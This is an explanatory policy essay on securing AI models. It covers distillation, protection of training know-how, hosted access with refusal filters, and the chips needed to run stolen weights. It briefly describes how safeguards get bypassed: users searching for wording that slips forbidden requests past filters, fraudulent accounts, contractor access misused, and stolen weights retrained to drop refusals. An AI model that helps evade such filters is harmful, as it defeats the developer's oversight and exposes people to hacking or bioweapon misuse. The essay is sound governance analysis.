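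Distillation has worked much better for reasoning, where the answers show each step towards a solution. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller open models. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved only 47 percent. However, DeepSeek had access to R1's full reasoning, while some American companies show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning, partly to make copying harder.

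If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. This suggests that distillation from these exchanges could have improved a model's reasoning or programming late in its training, but could not have replaced the main training run. A company would still have needed a strong model of its own and the chips to train it.

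Distillation lets a competent follower save time and some computing power. It is less useful for overtaking the leader, because the follower learns from a model that already exists. Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, limiting requests and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, but they cannot stop it completely while selling useful answers to the public.

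### Protecting know-how

The methods for training a model may be worth more to a rival than any one set of weights, because weights go out of date while a good method can also improve the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to this kind of knowledge. It identifies 44 ways to obtain it and proposes five levels of protection, matched to the earlier framework's five classes of attacker.

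Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across source code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass on a valuable idea. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for years would not prevent such small leaks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what their own work requires and few people ever see a complete method. At the lower levels, this mostly extends good company practice. At the upper two, it could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and ordinary conversation between colleagues. AI researchers are used to sharing ideas, so such rules might slow the work or cause some of them to leave.

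Even strict rules would leave large gaps, because employees may take their experience to competitors and other researchers may discover the same method independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights deserve protection, and leave companies to weigh the drawbacks. Secrecy seems most likely to delay the spread of a few recent methods that a company hasn't yet used in a public product.

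### Control through hosted access

A developer can also keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell only access to it. Customers send requests over the internet and receive the model's answers. The developer sees each request, as a DNA company sees each order, and can refuse dangerous ones, limit how much a customer uses the model, close an account or withdraw the model.

A company that hosts its model can restrict one ability while selling the rest, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced hacking requests but still helps ordinary customers with tasks such as writing a business plan. OpenAI planned to give the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers. Hosted access separates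 harmful from legitimate uses better than any control on chips, because a chip seller cannot see what a buyer will ask a model to do.

The filters can fail because users look for wording that gets forbidden requests past them. They can also fail because the same request, such as one to find a flaw in a program, may come from the program's owner or from a thief. Customers can also hide who they are. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but the companies it accused allegedly gained access through fraudulent accounts.

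Partners can be another weak point. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at finding software flaws. According to attacksurfaceai, an unauthorised group reached the model on launch day through access Anthropic had given a contractor. A developer can cut off such a group once it notices, but a group that stole the weights could keep using them.

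Hosted access gives most of the control to the company, which chooses its customers and writes the filters. A government can exercise that control only through the company, by law or persuasion, and a company under commercial pressure may loosen its own limits. The control also depends on the security of the weights. If a foreign agency stole Astra's weights, it could run the model without OpenAI's filters and retrain the model to answer requests it now refuses.

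### The chips needed to run a copy

A one-terabyte model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for the calculations. Many companies and universities could afford one such server, and a government certainly could. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the same model would need at least 13 of them, which in practice means two eight-chip servers.

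Running a model for many people takes much more hardware. If one server could handle 100 users at a time, serving a million at once would take 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips at eight per server. A government that wanted a stolen model to do the work of thousands of researchers might also need far more than one server. Even after a theft, chip controls could therefore limit how widely the thief used the weights.

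This protection is weak against harms that need only a few copies. One server may be enough for a criminal group to look for software flaws or for a terrorist to ask about a virus. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch estimated in 2025 that a person with one high-end gaming chip could run open models about as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can use 757 H100s in a foreign data centre, which would hold about 47 copies of a one-terabyte model at 16 chips each.

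### Rating on the six properties

The same file rates very differently before and after it gets out.

| Property | Closed weights on the developer's servers | Published or leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Medium: nobody can run the model without them, but another model may do the same job | Medium: users can often switch to a similar model |
| Detectable | Medium: the developer can log access, but a theft leaves the original in place | Low: anyone can run a copy privately |
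| Excludable | High against ordinary users and many criminals, doubtful against the strongest states | Low: nobody can recall the copies |
| Measurable | Medium: size and training compute are easy to state, dangerous abilities are not | Low: nobody can count the copies or see their use |
| Concentrated | High: few companies have the best models | Low |
| Separable | Medium to high: the developer can refuse particular customers and requests | Low: users can remove the restrictions |
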